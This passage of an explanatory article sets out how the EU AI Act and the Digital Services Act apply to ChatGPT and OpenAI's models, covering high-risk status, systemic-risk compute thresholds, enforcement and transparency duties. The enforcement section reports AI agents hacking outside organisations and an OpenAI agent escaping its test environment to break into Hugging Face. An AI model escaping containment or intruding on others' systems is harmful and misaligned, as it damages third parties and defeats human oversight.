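BSA also sees a conflict with Article 25, under which a company that gives a system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. BSA fears that the original provider would share responsibility for a change it did not make and could not see. This objection is less convincing, because if OpenAI excluded CV ranking and an employer used ChatGPT for it anyway, Article 25 would still make the employer the provider. Under paragraph 12, OpenAI would remain responsible only for uses it had left within the system's purpose. Article 25 would, however, apply less often, because fewer general-purpose systems would start out as not high-risk.

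BSA also asked for more modest changes in its earlier reply to the consultation, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026). It wanted the Commission to take usage policies into account and to give examples of sufficient contractual limits. Paragraph 12 already includes usage policies among the relevant materials, but it gives no examples. A provider therefore cannot tell whether one sentence banning "high-risk uses under the AI Act" is enough or whether it has to list each use in every document. EPD also asked the Commission to say which safeguards are sufficient, although it wants more chatbots covered and BSA wants fewer.

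### Who would carry the provider's duties

Whether ChatGPT is already high-risk determines who has the heavier legal duties when an employer uses it to rank applicants. If it is not high-risk, the employer becomes the provider under Article 25. *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026), from the law-firm blog Data Protection Report, warns organisations of this outcome, including those that build an AI agent to sift CVs. If ChatGPT is already high-risk, the employer's use does not change its status. OpenAI then has the provider's duties, and the employer is only a deployer, with lighter duties such as telling applicants that it uses AI.

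A provider that fails to meet its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to CEE Legal Matters. OpenAI therefore has a reason to exclude high-risk uses, and an employer that wants to rank applicants has a reason to prefer a supplier that allows such uses. Savova told the outlet that the most advanced business customers already look at acceptable-use policies when they negotiate licences.

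Classifying all of ChatGPT as high-risk would also make a company the deployer of a high-risk system even if its staff only used ChatGPT to draft emails. CEE Legal Matters raised this problem with an example of a few privileged clients, and suggested that the duties attached to high-risk systems would seem disproportionate for everyone else. OpenAI might avoid this problem by selling a separate product for high-risk uses and excluding those uses from the standard ChatGPT.

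An exemption for older systems probably would not help OpenAI for long. The European Commission explains in the draft that the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 only if their design changes significantly from that date. OpenAI regularly replaces the models behind ChatGPT, and a supervisor could well regard a new model as a significant change. BSA has asked to move the cut-off to 2 December 2027 to match the postponed duties. Providers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design of their systems does not change.

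### Who decides

The Act leaves classification to the provider, so OpenAI has to make the first assessment. Under paragraph 13 of the draft guidelines, the competent market surveillance authorities, which enforce the rules for AI systems, supervise that assessment. A provider in doubt can ask them or the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. The authorities will probably give the final guidelines considerable weight, but they do not have to follow them.

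A rejected job applicant could start a dispute. CEE Legal Matters describes an applicant who uses data protection law to find out that an AI system influenced the rejection. If the applicant complained, an authority would have to decide whether the employer or OpenAI was the provider, and the company it named could challenge that decision in court.

The Court of Justice of the EU would make the final decision, but a judgment is unlikely before 2028 because the rules for Annex III systems do not apply until December 2027. The court could accept the Commission's approach or hold that a provider does not intend a use merely because it foresaw and failed to exclude it.

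## The duties that do apply to ChatGPT and its models

OpenAI already has legal duties in the EU for ChatGPT and the models behind it, whatever the Court of Justice eventually decides about high-risk status. Chapter V of the AI Act covers the models, and Article 50 covers ChatGPT as a system. Since August 2026, ChatGPT has also been subject to stricter rules under a separate law on online services. All of these rules are easy to mistake for high-risk status.

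### Duties for every general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Article 53*, the official online text, requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act;
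- adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to detect and respect rightsholders' opt-outs;
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for such models.

These duties apply however the model is used, but the information OpenAI must give other companies matters most when they use the model in a high-risk system. For example, a bank that builds a credit scorer on an OpenAI model needs that information to document its own system.

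A company cannot avoid its duties under Article 53 by offering a model only inside its own product. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, explains that a model generally counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into a system and markets that system. OpenAI would therefore have these duties even for a model available only through ChatGPT.

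Even specialists don't always distinguish the model from the product. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, a guide for privacy professionals, uses the training data of "ChatGPT 3" to illustrate the definition of a model, which confuses the chatbot ChatGPT with the model GPT-3. OpenAI's *A Primer on the EU AI Act* (2024) introduces the duties above as requirements for providers of general-purpose "models and systems", although Article 53 mentions only models. These slips are harmless in themselves, but a reader who thinks ChatGPT is a model, and then learns that such models can pose "systemic risk", may well conclude that ChatGPT is high-risk.

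### Systemic risk and the compute threshold

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models. The Commission's examples include cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and loss of human control over AI. The definition includes foreseeable harm, whereas Article 6 classifies systems by the use their provider intends.

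*Article 51* of the AI Act places a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes high-impact capabilities as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model has them once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single calculations, such as an addition or a multiplication). The Commission can make its decision on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

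Engineers usually estimate this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and by the number of training tokens (the pieces of text it learns from). The six is there because, for each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four to work out how to correct the parameters. For a hypothetical model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens:

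6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

This is 3.6 times the threshold, so the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk. The same model would have passed the threshold after about 4.2 trillion tokens. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on the same 15 trillion tokens would need only 7.2 × 10^23 operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. The estimate may be too low for models that get a lot of further training after the initial run, since Article 51 counts the cumulative amount of computation.

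How a model is used does not affect this calculation. A CV-ranking tool built on the small model is high-risk, even though the model itself is not presumed to pose systemic risk. The large model is presumed to pose systemic risk even when it is used in a holiday-planning chatbot, which is not high-risk.

A provider must notify the AI Office within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a model will meet it, according to recital 112 of the Act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. The company may therefore have to report a model before training ends. Article 52(6) also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, but it is unclear whether the Commission has done so yet. OpenAI's most capable models almost certainly belong on the list. The Commission wrote in 2024 that a handful of companies developed such models, and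 OpenAI has been a leading developer throughout.

Providers of these models have further duties under Article 55, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* sets out. They must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it behave dangerously;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including those from the model's development;
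- document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

Some of the Article 55 duties resemble those for high-risk systems, which also include risk management, incident reports and security. But Article 55 does not require a conformity assessment or a CE marking, and it addresses society-wide harm. The high-risk requirements are meant for narrower problems, such as a ranking tool that unfairly rejects an applicant.

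### What OpenAI has done

On 11 July 2025 OpenAI announced that it would sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document that providers can use to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Providers that do not follow the code must show compliance in another adequate way. OpenAI evidently considers itself bound by the code, since it now accepts complaints through its AI Act help page about its compliance with the code's copyright chapter.

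On the same page, OpenAI refers to published summaries of the content it used to train its models and offers a form through which customers can request model documentation. It has also published a Frontier Governance Framework, in which it explains how its safety and security practices align with the code. The framework builds on OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework for evaluating severe risks. On paper, these steps address most of what Articles 53 and 55 require, but it is up to the AI Office to judge whether the summaries are detailed enough and the evaluations good enough.

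In September 2024 OpenAI also signed the core commitments of the AI Pact, a voluntary Commission scheme, which include mapping, as far as feasible, the AI systems it provides or deploys in high-risk areas. Such a map would help show how OpenAI classifies ChatGPT, but the company does not appear to have published one. Its 2024 primer comes closest, giving chatbots as an example of systems with only limited requirements, but that passage is about chatbots in general and predates the Commission's draft guidelines.

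### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines, according to the law firm blog WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The maximum fine, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, is the same as for high-risk systems.

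The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55.

OpenAI is also under investigation in what may become the first real test of these powers. In October, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their AI agents had hacked outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) recounts that an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but the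 AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post.

It is unclear whether the Act covers such an incident. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market, and lawyers told reporters that this exemption means the Act does not cover testing. However, Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, and the exemption would be hard to invoke for a model that was already on the market at the time of the incident. If the lawyers are right, a company might have no duty under Article 55 to report a dangerous escape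 by a model it never released.

The AI Office does not appear to have fined OpenAI as of early December 2026. A fine over this incident would not make ChatGPT high-risk, because the investigation concerns how OpenAI secures and tests its models.

### Transparency duties for ChatGPT itself

Article 50 applies to AI systems, so it covers ChatGPT directly. It has applied since 2 August 2026, and *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Goodwin, stresses that its duties do not depend on whether a system is high-risk. A chatbot that interviews job applicants and scores their answers would therefore have to meet both Article 50 and the high-risk duties once the latter begin. The Commission's pyramid of risk levels can mislead because it seems to put each system on a single level.

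The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that if an AI system talks directly with people, its provider must design it so that they know from the start that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. This is probably obvious to someone who opens the ChatGPT app, but the Commission wants the exception read narrowly. A shop that builds a customer-service agent called "Anna" on an OpenAI model and offers it under the shop's own name is the provider of that agent, and would have more reason than OpenAI to add a notice.

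Providers must also mark synthetic audio, images, video and text as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. Source code, very short strings of text and help with standard editing are exempt. This duty began on 2 December 2026 for systems on the market before 2 August 2026, including ChatGPT.

The marking requirement is hardest for OpenAI to meet with text. Its help page describes watermarks for images and audio but none for text, and in August Gao reported that the company planned to extend its marking to text as standards matured. The Act takes account of cost and of the limits of each type of content, so OpenAI may argue that reliable marks for text are not yet feasible. That argument would be weaker if competitors marked text reliably. Anthropic, for example, told reporters that readers would not notice its text watermark and that it planned to offer a tool for detecting it, according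 to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). OpenAI has also signed a second code of practice, on the transparency of AI-generated content, as have more than 180 other organisations on the Commission's first list of signatories.

Deployers also have duties. A city council that publishes a ChatGPT-written notice about a disease outbreak must label it as AI-generated, unless someone with relevant knowledge has reviewed its substance and not just its spelling, or an editor has taken control of the content.

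National authorities enforce Article 50 for most systems. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) states that the AI Office is responsible for systems whose provider also made the underlying model. This includes ChatGPT. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is the same as for breaching the model duties.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

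On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services and illegal content. The Straits Times ran a report on this by the news agency AFP under the headline *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026). The headline was accurate, but someone who had heard that the EU regulates AI by levels of risk could easily have thought that ChatGPT had moved up a level.

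ChatGPT fell under the DSA's strictest rules because of its number of users. Those rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, and OpenAI had reported around 159 million, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*. The Commission did not have to examine ChatGPT's intended purpose or the computing power behind its models.

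OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to the European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026). It must assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of its service, such as the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, elections or users' mental health. The DSA uses "systemic risks" to mean the effects of a widely used service, while the AI Act ties the term to a model's capabilities. The two sets of duties can overlap in practice. Lena-Maria Boswald of the German think tank Interface told AFP that OpenAI already had risk-management duties under the AI Act but that the DSA "could widen the scope".

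The DSA designation may cover only part of ChatGPT. Drawing on reporting by Politico, Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that it covers the functions that retrieve information but leaves out most conversations. The DSA should apply if a user asks ChatGPT to list the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for. That discussion is closer to the voting advice that could count as a high-risk use under the AI Act. Fines under the DSA can reach 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue, twice the maximum percentage for breaches of the AI Act's model and transparency rules.

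### The four labels compared

| Label | What it attaches to | What triggers it | ChatGPT's status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk (AI Act, Article 6) | An AI system | An intended purpose covered by Annex I or Annex III | Not listed by name; open to dispute under the draft guidelines; duties for Annex III uses start on 2 December 2027 |
| Systemic risk (AI Act, Article 51) | A general-purpose AI model | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10^25 training operations, or a Commission decision | Cannot apply to ChatGPT itself; almost certainly applies to OpenAI's most capable models |
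| Transparency duties (AI Act, Article 50) | An AI system, with some duties for deployers | Direct interaction with people, or certain AI-generated content | In force since 2 August 2026; marking of content since 2 December 2026 |
| Very large online search engine (DSA) | An online service | At least 45 million average monthly users in the EU | Designated on 31 August 2026; additional duties due by January 2027 |
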